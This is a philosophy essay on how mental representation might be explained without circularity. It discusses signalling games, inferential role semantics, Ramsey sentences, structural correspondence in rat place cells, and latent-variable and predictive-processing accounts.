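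Against theories that explain representation by the organisation of mechanisms, Wu argues that any informative account of why a state represents will mention a system already organised to use that state as representing something. This seems to confuse what a representation is with what must exist before there is one. The stones of an arch must all support one another for it to stand, but builders can make one without starting from an arch. A definition can likewise require organised use without implying that the use came before the first representation. Wu's objection is fair against a theory that defines representation this way without explaining how the organisation arose.

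The urn model has more difficulty with the third mark. Failure does make a difference within the game, because neither player adds a ball. But this happens whether the sender sent the wrong signal or the receiver chose the wrong act, so nothing in the players distinguishes a false signal from a bad response to a true one. However, Wu describes the mark as a failure "recognized within the system's own organization", and recognising something is ordinarily a way of representing it. By Wu's own first condition, "recognized" needs a non-intentional reading before we can use the mark to judge a theory of the first representation.

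### How senders and receivers arise

The urn model presupposes some organisation, because the modeller decides in advance who sends, who receives and which signals they can use. Barrett and Skyrms (2015), in *Self-Assembling Games*, examine how these roles could arise. They start from "decisions", meaning only behaviours that reinforcement can strengthen, with no deliberation. For them, an agent is any system whose actions can depend on those of other systems.

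Suppose an animal bares its teeth before it bites, only because biting requires it. Another animal that happens to back away when it sees the teeth avoids injury, and becomes more likely to back away next time. Barrett and Skyrms call this a cue-reading game, a signalling game in which one side has no choice, since the first animal bares its teeth whatever the other does. But once others back away, an animal that bares its teeth can win without a fight, so selection or learning may turn the movement into a threat, which makes the first animal a sender.

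The receiver's response can also come first. Females in one group of related frog species share preferences for certain features of calls, including low-pitched "chucks". Males of different species seem to have evolved calls that exploit different preferences the females already had. In both cases, one side's behaviour exists before any signalling, and the other side adapts to it.

Reinforcement can also produce the signals themselves. In another of Barrett and Skyrms's models, each of the sender's urns starts with a single black ball. When the sender draws the black ball, it produces a new signal, which it keeps only if the act that follows succeeds. They use this rule to model how a jay might learn to put seven stimuli in order, with two senders and a receiver, all parts of one bird. In about 99 per cent of simulated runs, the success rate over ten million rounds was above 75 per cent.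 This extends the idea from communication between animals to states inside a single brain, where mental representations would have to be.

Barrett and Skyrms still stipulate what each agent responds to. *Self-Assembling Games and the Evolution of Salience* (Barrett 2020) relaxes this assumption too, by letting reinforcement determine which sources of information agents attend to. The remaining assumptions are that the agents are physically sensitive to some differences, can behave in more than one way, and tend to repeat behavior that is rewarded. Biologists can explain how simple organisms came to have these traits without supposing that the organisms represented anything. So Wu's regress seems to stop for simple signals.

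It is less clear how far this explanation extends to thought, whose parts we can recombine. Freeborn discusses a game with four states: a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender's signals distinguish dresses from suits, and another's distinguish red from blue. A standard receiver can learn the right response to all four pairs of signals, but it learns only what to do with each pair, even though it may seem to understand each signal separately. If it forgets what it has learned about one signal, it also loses the information in the other, so it cannot use "red" on its own. Freeborn shows that a receiver that learns from each signal separately can still use "red" when it does not know whether the professor is wearing a dress or a suit.

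## Defining representations by their relations to one another

The accounts so far mostly define each mental state's content separately, by linking it to something in the world. But mental states also lead to one another. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain makes the path slippery, will tend to conclude that the path is slippery. According to inferential role semantics, a state's content is its place in a network of such inferences. A state means "rain" if it follows from the right states and leads to the right others.

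The theory can assign contents to states like "if" and "prime number", which no object causes the way horses cause the "horse" state. It can also distinguish "fly" from "small dark thing", even in a pond where the flies are the only small dark things, because only "fly" leads to the thought "it has six legs". But it defines each representation in terms of others, so its defenders have to respond to the objection that it is circular.

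### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with others, and looking those up only leads to more. This would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because the learner, like a cryptologist deciphering an ancient script, can draw on a first language and knowledge of the world. In a harder version, the learner has no first language, only the dictionary. Harnad thinks this version is impossible, and that a mind consisting only of symbols would face a similar task.

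The learner would need to know only a small share of a dictionary's words in advance to learn the rest from definitions. In *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), Picard, Lord and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of words that define other words, and found that about 10 per cent of a dictionary forms a "kernel" of words that define one another and all the rest. But the learner doesn't need to know the whole kernel. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", someone who knows "not" and either adjective can work out the other. She only needs to know enough words to break every such circle. According to *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), the smallest sets of words that can define all the others each contain about 1 per cent of the dictionary, and every dictionary has a huge number of these sets.

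So the base clause for a vocabulary could be small, and we could choose its words in many ways, but it could not be empty. These figures describe dictionaries, which are written for people who already speak the language, so we can't infer from them how many concepts a mind must acquire from outside its network of inferences.

A defender of inferential role semantics can object that Harnad's learner is trying to find out what the words mean, whereas the theory is about what gives them meaning. The network might give a state its content even if nobody could discover that content by studying the network. The objection is fair, but the theorist still has to show that we can define all the states in the network without circularity, and that the pattern of relations among them is enough to give them their contents.

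### Defining every term at once

Frank Ramsey, whose idea about belief inspired success semantics, also devised a way of removing theoretical terms from a theory. David Lewis turned it into a general method of definition in 1970. We can illustrate the method with a toy theory of a rat that has three mental states: a desire for water, a belief that there is water nearby, and an intention to drink. The theory makes four claims:

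1. Lack of water in the body causes the desire.
2. A water bottle in front of the eyes causes the belief.
3. The desire and the belief together cause the intention, but neither causes it alone.
4. The intention causes licking at the bottle's spout.

If we define the belief as the state that a bottle causes and that, together with the desire, causes the intention, we also have to define the desire and the intention. Their definitions will mention the belief, which seems circular.

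The method starts by treating the whole theory as a single long sentence. We then replace each mental term with a variable, writing x for the desire, y for the belief and z for the intention. The sentence becomes: "Lack of water in the body causes x, a water bottle in front of the eyes causes y, x and y together cause z but neither causes it alone, and z causes licking at the spout." If we abbreviate this as T(x, y, z), the next step is to assert that some states in the rat stand in these relations:

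$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\; T(x, y, z)$$

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. It contains no mental terms, and whether it is true depends on what goes on inside the rat. If exactly one trio of states fits, we can define all three terms at once. The desire is the state in the x position, the intention is the state in the z position, and

$$\text{the belief} = \text{the } y \text{ such that } \exists x\,\exists z\; T(x, y, z)$$

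This definition is not circular because x and z work like the unknowns in a pair of equations, so we don't need to know beforehand what they stand for. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 each mention both unknowns, and together they imply that x is 7 and y is 3. Each mental state still depends on the others for its place in the theory, but the definition of "belief" no longer depends on the definition of "desire".

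The method defines only the terms it replaces, so the remaining words must already be clear. If we apply it to two states that interpret each other, we get "x interprets y and y interprets x", and "interprets" still needs a definition. "Infers" would cause the same problem, since an inference is ordinarily a step from one content to another that the first supports. The toy theory avoids this problem by using "causes". But not every causal step between thoughts is an inference. For example, thinking of a saddle may make someone think of horses. A theorist who wants to include only inferences therefore needs another way to pick them out.

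### What ties the network to the world

Suppose we keep only the third claim, which is about how the rat's states affect one another. The theory is then only that x and y together cause z but neither causes it alone. This cannot distinguish the desire from the belief, because swapping x and y makes no difference. It is also true of petrol vapour and a spark, which together cause an explosion. A more complicated theory would exclude the explosion, but the pattern it described could still occur in something that had nothing to do with water.

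The toy theory's claims about the body, the bottle and the spout link it to water. They serve the same purpose as the words Harnad's learner must already know, but they also bring back the problems of causal theories. The bottle affects the rat only through the light that reaches its eyes, and a bottle of clear oil would have the same effect. The definition therefore does not determine whether y means "water nearby", "clear liquid nearby" or "light of a certain pattern". We originally called y the belief that there is water nearby, but nothing in T(x, y, z) requires that label. Lewis's method identifies the state that has a certain role, but does not explain why a state with that role has that content.

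Harnad proposes that certain internal states connect the simplest symbols to the world. "Icons" copy the patterns that objects cast on our senses, and feature detectors respond to the features of those patterns that distinguish, say, horses from other things. Once we have attached the words "horse" and "stripes" to detectors, we can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes. Harnad regards the connection between a detector and horses as purely causal, and grants that an icon does not mean a horse any more than a camera's image does. But the disjunction problem returns if cows at dusk also set off the detector. Harnad says a detector should separate the members of a category from anything that could be confused with them, but this assumes that we already know the category.

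A realistic network would also contain thousands of inferences, and people differ in which ones they make. Someone who thinks whales are fish infers "it has gills" from "it is a whale", but a zoologist does not. If every inference helps fix content, these two people mean different things by "whale" and by every other word connected with it. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, warns that everyone's concepts might then be incommensurable. We could avoid this by counting only the inferences that belong to a concept's meaning and ignoring beliefs about the world. But many philosophers doubt that we can separate the two, and it would be circular to do so by asking which inferences are correct because of what the words mean.

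Perhaps two people need only have networks that are similar enough. Lewis allowed a state to count if it nearly fits the theory. But to compare two networks, we have to match each state in one with a state in the other, and we cannot do this by looking for states with the same content. The states' links to perception and action can provide a starting point for matching them. This may be enough for psychologists. Pesonen reports that they widely treat concepts as malleable bodies of knowledge that vary from person to person.

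"Two-factor" theories combine causal links and inferential roles from the outset. Pesonen repeats the objection that if the two factors always give a state the same referent, one of them is redundant, and if they give it different referents, the theory provides no way to choose between them. This dilemma seems to assume that both factors have to determine the reference of the same states. Causal links might instead fix the reference of a few states, and inferential roles might fix that of the rest in relation to those few. The dilemma is harder to avoid for a concept like "whale", because people both see whales and hold mistaken beliefs about them.

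### Maps without readers

Internal states can also be related in ways that have little to do with inference. On a map, the distances between dots mirror the distances between towns, and some philosophers think internal states represent things in much the same way. Since the map of London seemed to need a reader, these philosophers have to explain what the mirroring contributes to representation when there is no reader.

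The philosopher Robert Cummins described a toy car that has no driver and cannot sense the walls of its track. A card inside the car has a winding slit, and a pin in the slit steers the wheels. As the car rolls forward, its rear axle pulls the card along, so the pin follows the slit. When the slit bends right, the car turns right. If the bends in the slit match those in the track, the car reaches the end without hitting the walls. The match explains why the car gets through, even though nothing in the car looks at the card.

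In general, a structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations. Let V be a relation among some internal states, and let H be a relation among some things in the world. Suppose a function f assigns one of these things to each state and leaves none of them out. It is a structural correspondence if, for any two states,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \;\leftrightarrow\; H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

For a map, f could take each dot to a town, V could relate dots that are within 5 centimetres of each other, and H could relate towns that are within 5 kilometres of each other.

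Correspondence alone does not determine what a state represents. A card with one wrong bend does not match the track, but it perfectly matches another possible track. If the card represented whatever track it matched, it could never be wrong. In a toy car, the builder's intentions can settle which track the card is supposed to match, but a definition of original content needs something else.

The example philosophers discuss most comes from the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. It contains "place cells", each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular area. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and these links mirror the distances between the places. The cells' physical arrangement does not, since, as Artiga (2026) explains in *Understanding Structural Representations*, cells that sit side by side are no more likely than others to respond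 to neighbouring places. Before a rat runs along a path, the cells for places on the path sometimes fire in the order in which the rat will reach them. If the rat tries out several routes in this way and takes the one with the shortest sequence, it is using relations among its cells to find a short route.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a set of conditions taken mainly from Paweł Gładziejewski. On this view, internal states represent if they structurally correspond to something relevant to a task, guide action by means of this correspondence, can operate when that thing is absent, and belong to a system that can detect errors. The last condition need not make the definition circular by presupposing content, although detecting an error seems to involve representing it. Lee and Calder also describe error detection as a process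 in which a mismatch makes behaviour fail and the system then changes its states so that they correspond better. A failure can cause such a change without anything in the system representing the failure.

### Newman's objection

The idea of correspondence itself faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Newman argued that if we could know only the structure of the physical world, as Bertrand Russell claimed, we would know hardly anything about it except how many things it contains. His argument applies equally to internal states.

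Suppose a rat has three internal states, a, b and c, and its surroundings contain three locations: a nest, a stream and some food. The stream is next to the nest and the food, which are not next to each other. We can pair the states with the locations in any way, and then define a relation V that holds between two states whenever the locations paired with them are next to each other.

| Location paired with a | Location paired with b | Location paired with c | Pairs of states related by V |
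|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | Stream | Food | a and b, b and c |
| Stream | Nest | Food | a and b, a and c |
| Nest | Food | Stream | a and c, b and c |

Every row satisfies the condition for a structural correspondence because we constructed V from the pairing, without examining the rat. Three coins in someone's pocket would correspond to the locations just as well. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, then saying that some states structurally correspond to some locations means only that there are at least as many states as locations.

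This objection would also apply to the toy theory of the thirsty rat if we replaced "causes" with a variable. Almost any three things in the rat would then satisfy the theory, because we could always define a relation by listing the pairs it needed to contain. The Ramsey sentence is a substantial claim only because "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning.

One reply is to count only causally real relations. Suppose that a and b tend to activate each other, as do b and c, but a and c do not. Only two of the six ways to pair the states with the locations now preserve the relation. Both pair b with the stream, but a could go with the nest and c with the food, or the other way round, because the pattern is the same from either end. More places and more varied distances would usually remove this ambiguity. Statisticians face a similar ambiguity when they look for hidden factors in data. Even a map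 without this symmetry could correspond to more than one thing. The rat's three states, for example, correspond to any three neighbouring stations on a railway line. Requiring a causally real relation inside the rat therefore doesn't determine which things outside it the states are about.

### When a system exploits a correspondence

People who use maps and models can decide what these represent. In *Scientific representation*, Mauricio Suárez argues against reducing representation in science to similarity or isomorphism (a one-to-one structural correspondence). He holds that scientists often use such relations to represent things, but that representation does not consist in them. He also considers scientists' purposes essential to representation. Even if this view is right about science, it cannot provide a base clause, because purposes themselves have content. Pesonen likewise notes that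 scientists can stipulate what their models represent, but a theory of mental representation cannot appeal to such stipulations.

Nicholas Shea tries to replace the user's purposes with facts about how a system works. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he argues that a correspondence can help to determine content only if the system uses it. In his later account, for a correspondence to be usable, or "exploitable", the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system's "task functions". These are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or their contribution to the system's survival has stabilised. The system exploits the correspondence if that correspondence directly helps to explain how the system performs these functions.

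The account excludes correspondences that make no difference to the animal, as the monkeys with three alarm calls show. Eagles are usually higher above the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We can define a relation among the calls that mirrors this order, but the monkeys rely only on the link between each call and a predator. A monkey that hears the eagle call looks up without comparing that call with the others.

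If a rat chooses routes as Shea supposes, the links among its place cells affect which sequence is shortest, and the rat reaches food by a short route because the links mirror distances. Co-activation between two cells therefore represents that two places are close together. Where each cell fires as the rat moves about determines which places these are, and also which end of the pattern is the nest and which is the food.

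Several words in Shea's account could implicitly refer to content. A relation "matters" to a rat if it plays a part in how the rat's task functions came about, whether or not the rat cares about it. "Sensitive" means that a change in the relation among the states systematically affects what happens next. Shea's full definition also says that the states implement an algorithm. "Algorithm", like Eliasmith's "computational description", must refer only to physical processes, not to operations on representations. Shea also allows deliberate design to help establish the task functions of artefacts such as Cummins's car, but a definition of original content can leave that case out.

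What explains the rat's success is a fact about the rat and its surroundings, and doesn't depend on the theorist's interests. Suppose that co-activation matched differences in light between places more exactly than it matched distances, and a theorist therefore preferred to say that the cells represent light. The rat's route would still be short because the places on it are close together, and differences in light would help to explain this only if they correlated with distances. Some contents may still be imprecise, since "close" and "within 20 centimetres" could explain the rat's success about equally well.

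Shea's account also explains individual successes better than teleosemantics, which explains little about any one catch by the frog. The match between a rat's cells and its surroundings helps explain why the rat took a short route on a particular occasion. A rat with the same history but a poor match would probably have taken a longer route, so citing the match does more than restate that the rat succeeded.

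It is less certain whether rats exploit the correspondence. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to critics of his book, Shea (2021) discusses three ways the philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks place cells could work. The rat's brain might store a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved, run through separate chains of cells and rely on the time each step takes, or let activity spread through one large network. Shea agrees that the list would not be a structural representation and that only the large network would be a "cognitive map". He also admits that much of the evidence he cited is consistent with the list, and that it has not yet been shown conclusively that sequences of place cells guide the rat's choices. But these questions are about which cells affect which, and researchers can investigate them without first deciding what any cell represents.

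### Five meanings of "exploit"

Artiga argues that philosophers have meant different things by "exploiting a correspondence." He sets out five definitions, each stricter than the one before, and gives a mechanism that seems to meet each of them.

| What the definition adds | Example |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states | A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound reaches it |
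| The system also relies on relations among the states | A bee's learned association between a colour and nectar |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that respond when other neurons fire in step |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | A bee's comparison of its present view with a stored "snapshot" of a feeding place |
| The states can operate without current input from the world | A rat's place cells |

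The weakest definition of structural representation includes simple detectors, which is a problem for philosophers who want to exclude them. The cricket's cell fires about 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and ultrasound has a frequency about 20,000 times that of ordinary background noise, so a relation between the cell's two states mirrors a relation between the two conditions. Artiga imagines an injection that makes the cell fire 100 times as fast when it is on, but still only in response to ultrasound. The cricket would escape from bats as often as before, so the relation between the two firing rates does not help it escape.

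The bee's association passes a similar test. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the bees there learn to associate pink with nectar. When the paint disappears, they do worse than bees that learned to associate yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers, because the link between yellow and nectar lasts. But this mechanism might be just two linked detectors. If the second definition includes it, that definition still does not clearly separate detectors from anything more interesting.

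Artiga therefore doubts that exploiting a correspondence is what makes place cells such a clear case of representation. The cricket's cell also exploits one, in a broad sense, so the difference may be due to the additional features, such as the ability to operate without current input. He also doubts that these features form a natural group. Circadian clocks, which keep track of the time of day, can run for days without light, but they need not exploit relations among their states.

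The first argument depends on counting what the cricket does as the same kind of exploitation. Shea would not count it, because nothing in the cricket responds to the relation between the two firing rates. But his condition seems to include neurons that respond to synchronous firing, which may be how the brain registers that the yellow thing and the round thing are one object. Artiga could reasonably ask whether this is a clear case of representation or only a sophisticated detector.

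The strictest definition, which requires that states can operate without current input, also risks circularity. This ability seems important because it lets an animal reason about things that are absent or do not exist, and "reason about" is an intentional term. Requiring only that current input does not drive the states avoids the circularity, but the circadian clock also meets that condition. Shea thinks we should not require independence from current input at all. Replying to the neuroscientist John Krakauer, he says that behaviour without current input may provide better evidence of representations, but that simpler systems can have them too. He compares this to general relativity, which applies to both Mercury's orbit and the path of a cannonball, although we need it to explain only the orbit.

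Artiga's criticism concerns what makes a state a representation, not what determines its content. Relations among states may still help with content. A rat's hippocampus might acquire a new place cell that no location sets off directly. If the rat uses this cell's links to other cells in choosing routes, the cell could represent a place solely through those links. If the links correspond to distances of 30 centimetres from the nest and 40 centimetres from the stream, and the nest and stream are 50 centimetres apart, two places fit, one on either side of the line between them. A link to a cell for a third place, away from that line, would settle which one the new cell represents. The new cell's content depends on the contents of the other cells, but this is no more circular than learning a new word from words one already knows.

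## Representations as inferred latent structure

The new place cell, which no location activates directly, resembles what statisticians call a latent variable, an unobserved variable that accounts for dependence among observed ones. For example, if fever, a rash and a cough tend to occur together, a doctor may infer a disease that explains all three. Some neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers think perception works similarly. The brain receives only signals from the senses, so it has to infer the objects and events that cause them, and on this view its representations are the results of those inferences.

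A doctor already has beliefs about diseases, so a definition along these lines has to describe inference without assuming a reasoner who already has beliefs. Such a definition might provide a standard of error that needs no outside judge, because a system that infers hidden things also forms expectations about its own input and can register when they fail. Wu requires something like this of representations, and it was hard to get from the urn model.

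### Three sensors and a hidden cause

Suppose that a box contains a mouse half the time, and that three sensors on the box respond to sound, smell and warmth. Each sensor is active with probability 0.9 if the mouse is there and 0.1 if it is not. The sensors are otherwise independent, so once we know whether the mouse is there, one sensor tells us nothing more about the others. If the sound and smell sensors are active, the probability of a mouse is

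$$P(\text{mouse} \mid \text{sound, smell}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

Before any sensor responded, the probability that the warmth sensor would be active was 1/2. It is now

$$0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1 \approx 0.89$$

The probability that the warmth sensor then stays silent is only 0.11. If it does stay silent, a system that computes these numbers can register the mismatch without a teacher or designer. Registering the mismatch does not settle whether it is an error about the mouse.

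### Patterns that can fail

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, base a definition of representation on mismatches of this kind. They conclude that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents. This independence lets us remember, plan and imagine, but it also lets us be wrong, as when a piece of rope sets off someone's "snake" state. They reach this conclusion by first rejecting causal accounts, since smoke does not represent the fire that causes it. Requiring that a state also do something within a larger system does not help, because falling dominoes meet that requirement. The fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third. But the second tile's fall is enough to explain the third's, so we gain nothing by adding that the second represents the first.

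They reject teleosemantics because it bases the standard of error on history. The flies that earlier frogs caught are not part of this frog, so they cannot play a causal role inside it. Also, only an outside observer could grasp this history, and the observer would have to represent the frog's state, the flies and the past connection between them, which would start an interpreter regress.

The point about causal roles has some force, since a history of success explains little about any one catch. But the regress does not follow, because teleosemantics requires only that the history took place, not that anyone knows about it. The domino argument also seems to count against Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's own view. A walker's "snake" state is enough to explain why she makes a detour, whether or not there is a snake. Her behaviour depends on her stored information about snakes, which is where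 they locate the state's content.

On this account, a state is supposed to indicate something, for a given system, to the extent that the system itself can detect when it has applied the state wrongly. Representations correspond to "latent structures", which are things in the world that never show all their properties at once. Someone who infers a snake ahead assumes that it can bite, even though it is not biting now. She can use this assumption to plan a detour, and discover that it was false if the snake turns out to be a rope.

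Their main example is salt, which looks white, tastes salty, and makes people thirsty if they eat too much. They call each of these a "conditional bistable pattern". It is conditional because it holds only if the thing is salt, and bistable because its elements should be either mostly present or mostly absent. For example, tasting the salt and a salty taste should occur together or not at all. In a simplified version, salt has two patterns, one made up of "looking" and "white" and the other of "tasting" and "salty".

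| Active elements | State of the patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking, white | One complete, one off | Infer salt |
| Looking, white, tasting, salty | Both complete | Keep the hypothesis |
| Looking, white, tasting | One complete, one half complete | Reject salt |
| Looking, white, burning | An element that fits no pattern | Reject salt |

The last row matters because no system could store everything salt does not do, so by default, anything the known patterns do not account for counts against the hypothesis.

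Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also simulated a small neural circuit that works this way. It has one unit for salt and one for sugar, each of which can keep itself active and suppress the other. Each element, such as "salty", has two error units. One becomes active if the element is absent when it should be present, and the other if it is present when it should be absent. Together, the error units suppress the salt and sugar units. An error unit could also guide behaviour, for example by prompting someone who is curing meat to fetch the missing salt.

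This definition excludes many states that researchers call representations. Suppose a neural network that passes signals only from input to output has learned to sort faces by age by responding to wrinkles. If someone paints wrinkles on a young face and the network classifies it as old, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles are there. They do not think Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities based on evidence, is enough for representation either. In a world with only a red ball and a green ball, an agent could infer this way which ball it is looking at, but "ball A" would be little more than a label for visible redness. To be represented, the inferred thing must have hidden properties that the system could be wrong about.

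### What the circuit takes for granted

"Infer", "hypothesis" and "expect" are all intentional terms, so a definition that uses them needs to replace them with physical ones. For the mouse detector, this is fairly easy. Suppose one unit's voltage rises by one step for each active sensor and falls by one step for each silent one. The voltage can then track the odds of a mouse, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds:

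$$\log \frac{P(\text{mouse} \mid \text{sensors})}{P(\text{no mouse} \mid \text{sensors})} = \log \frac{P(\text{mouse})}{P(\text{no mouse})} + (a - s)\log 9$$

Here *a* is the number of active sensors and *s* is the number of silent ones. Each active sensor multiplies the odds by 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, and each silent one divides them by 9. Two active sensors raise the odds from 1:1 to 81:1, and a silent third sensor reduces them to 9:1. The unit doesn't need to understand probability to do this, just as the adding machine doesn't need to understand numbers.

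This physical sense of "inference" is weaker than the one often used in arguments about perception. *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* sets out a common argument that perception involves representations because it approximates Bayesian inference and inference requires representations. Someone who accepts that inference requires representations cannot also define representations as the products of inference without circularity. A definition can avoid this problem by using "inference" to mean only a process in which physical quantities change roughly as the rules of probability prescribe.

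These probabilities could be how often mice and active sensors occur in the world, or they could be physical values in the system, such as the unit's starting voltage and the size of each step. Neither has content, unlike the modeller's degrees of belief, which were ruled out earlier. The frequencies and the physical values may not match. If the box contains a mouse only one time in ten but the starting voltage is still suited to one time in two, the system will act after two active sensors as if the probability of a mouse were 0.99, when it is only 0.9. This mismatch between the system and its surroundings is a physical fact, but calling it a mistake assumes that the voltage ought to match the frequency of mice, and not the frequency of anything that is warm, squeaks and smells.

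The sensor states may already be representations. "Salty" and "white" look like contents, and in the simulated circuit they are simpler concepts at the bottom of a small hierarchy. If each of them also had to be inferred from a pattern of further representations, there would be a regress. By Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's own test, the regress seems to stop at the sensor states, because the system could not be wrong about a state that merely registers what is in plain sight. We can therefore treat the sensor states as a base case without content, and use "salty" only as a name for the activity of certain receptors on the tongue.

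This base case keeps the definition from being circular, but makes it harder to see how the "salt" state could be about a particular substance. Potassium chloride, which some people use as a salt substitute, is also white and salty. If it fitted every pattern a system had stored, the system could not detect any mistake in taking it for salt, so by this account there would be no mistake. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that a person can recognise the mistake about the rope "at least in principle", but it is unclear what this covers. If it covers only the patterns now stored, "salt" means "whatever has these effects on the senses". If it also covers what the system could learn later, the network that sorts faces might qualify, since further training could enable it to detect painted wrinkles.

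### Does the hidden variable belong to the system?

A device could make the same predictions about the warmth sensor without having any state for the mouse, by storing how often each of the eight possible patterns of active and silent sensors occurs. All three sensors are active 36.5 per cent of the time, and the sound and smell sensors are active without the warmth sensor 4.5 per cent of the time. When the sound and smell sensors are active, the device can therefore predict that the warmth sensor will be active with probability 36.5/41, again 0.89. A modeller could describe this device as estimating whether there is a mouse, but the hidden variable would exist only in the description.

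*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a post about work by John Wentworth and David Lorell, accepts descriptions of both kinds. It suggests that we can usefully attribute a model of the world to the bacterium *E. coli*, even though a single bacterium probably does no causal reasoning. More advanced agents probably do form probabilistic models, though their neurons or circuits may not look like such models when we examine them. Usefulness to a modeller is not enough to define original content, so we need a way to tell these two cases apart.

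One test is to intervene. In the circuit with a single voltage, the sound and smell sensors affect the prediction about warmth only through that voltage. Raising the voltage changes every prediction that depends on a mouse at once. No single state has this effect in the device that stores eight frequencies. The hidden variable therefore belongs to a system if one of the system's physical states plays that variable's role, and an experimenter can discover this without deciding what the state means.

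We also have a reason to expect such states in complex systems, where they can reduce how much has to be stored. With three sensors, storing the frequencies takes seven independent numbers, and so does a general model with one hidden cause. With ten sensors, the stored frequencies take 1,023 numbers and the model only 21. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya make a similar point about connections. If a system knows *N* facts about something, linking every fact directly to every other takes about *N*² connections, but linking each fact to one central unit in both directions takes only 2*N*. They add that the same structures recur in different settings, so a system that has learned about people in one setting does not have to start again in the next.

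### Are hidden variables causes?

Researchers often describe latent variables as the causes of the data, but "latent variable" can refer either to something in the world, such as a mouse, or to the unit in a circuit that tracks it. The mouse makes sounds that affect the sensors, and the sensors then raise the unit's voltage, so the unit doesn't cause the data. The dispute is about whether the values of a model's hidden variable must correspond to some cause in the world.

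The mathematics does not require this. A latent variable model obtains the probability of some data *x* by adding up over the possible values of a hidden variable *z*:

$$P(x) = \sum_{z} P(z)\,P(x \mid z)$$

This equation describes how probabilities are related, not what causes what. Suppose there is no mouse, and someone has wired the sensors together. The sound sensor is active at random half the time, and the smell sensor matches it 82 per cent of the time. The warmth sensor is active with probability 0.89 if both of the others are active, 0.5 if one is, and 0.11 if neither is. Apart from rounding, all eight patterns then occur as often as they did when there was sometimes a mouse. The model with a hidden cause still fits the data perfectly, even though nothing corresponds to that cause.

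The causal interpretation is more plausible when the hidden variable also explains change. Suppose a model of video of a moving ball has the ball's position and velocity as its hidden variables. A single frame does not show how fast the ball is moving, so it is a poor guide to the next frame. Position and velocity together predict where the ball will be, and the ball does produce the pattern of light, so it seems perverse to deny that these variables correspond to causes. But we say this because we know about balls and cameras. The model's fit to the frames would not have been enough to justify it.

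Action can provide some of the missing evidence. Activating the sound sensor by hand will affect the other two if the sensors are wired together, but not if a mouse is responsible. A system that can interfere with its surroundings can therefore distinguish between hypotheses that fit its passive observations equally well. We can describe this interference as movement and its effects, without assuming that the system intends to test anything. However, an animal cannot intervene on everything, and how far data can narrow down the possible hidden structures is a separate question.

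### Predictive processing

The most ambitious theory of this type is predictive processing, on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce "prediction error", the mismatch between the predictions and the input. It makes these predictions with a generative model, which specifies how hidden causes give rise to sensory signals. The model includes priors, the probabilities of the causes before the current evidence, and likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each cause. If prediction error is large, the brain can switch to a different hypothesis about the cause or act to make the input fit its predictions.

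Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, illustrates this with someone who sees what might be a tiger or a plush toy. The hypothesis "tiger" will usually lead to better predictions if there really is a tiger. He argues that a generative model is a representation because it works like a map, and so meets the conditions that Lee and Calder took mainly from his work. It resembles the world in that it reflects how causes produce sensations, how causes affect one another over time, and how common they are. The comparison with a map does not commit him to saying that someone reads the model. One condition is that the model guides action, but he points out that "action" in the theory means only activity that reduces prediction error, so the definition does not rely on the agent's desires or intentions.

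He also denies that the model's states are mere detectors. The brain generates its own signals, and the input only corrects them, so the world does not simply trigger the "tiger" hypothesis as it would a switch. This mechanism differs from a detector's, but that difference does not by itself give a state content, since a self-correcting process could in principle run in something that represents nothing.

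Much depends on whether the model has to resemble the world, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) reports that the literature is unclear about this. Standard treatments assume that an agent's model shares the structure of the process that generates its input, while other researchers argue that a model for guiding action need not capture it. A model that merely links sensations to suitable movements could keep prediction error low without being much like a map. Facchin (2021), in *Are generative models structural representations?*, also challenges Gładziejewski's conclusion and claims that no one has yet adequately justified the assumption that generative models represent by structural similarity.

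*Moderate Predictive Processing* proposes that the two sides disagree about the contents of generative models, not about what the models do. It finds that predictive processing constrains content too little to resolve the disagreement, and it calls for moderation in claims about whether the theory is representational. This seems right about the theory on its own. Predictive processing describes how a system selects a hypothesis, but the label "tiger" comes from the theorist unless something else connects the selected state with tigers.

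### The charge against priors

Wu argues that predictive processing cannot explain how representation began, because the brain needs a prior before it can infer anything. In a formal description, a prior can be just a probability distribution. But if the brain's model is a representation, the prior is a structured expectation about hidden conditions in the world, so it already has content. The model must already distinguish possible conditions by what they are, not only by which signals tend to occur together. Appealing to a more general prior, or "hyperprior", only raises the same question about the hyperprior, as the philosopher Jakob Hohwy has acknowledged.

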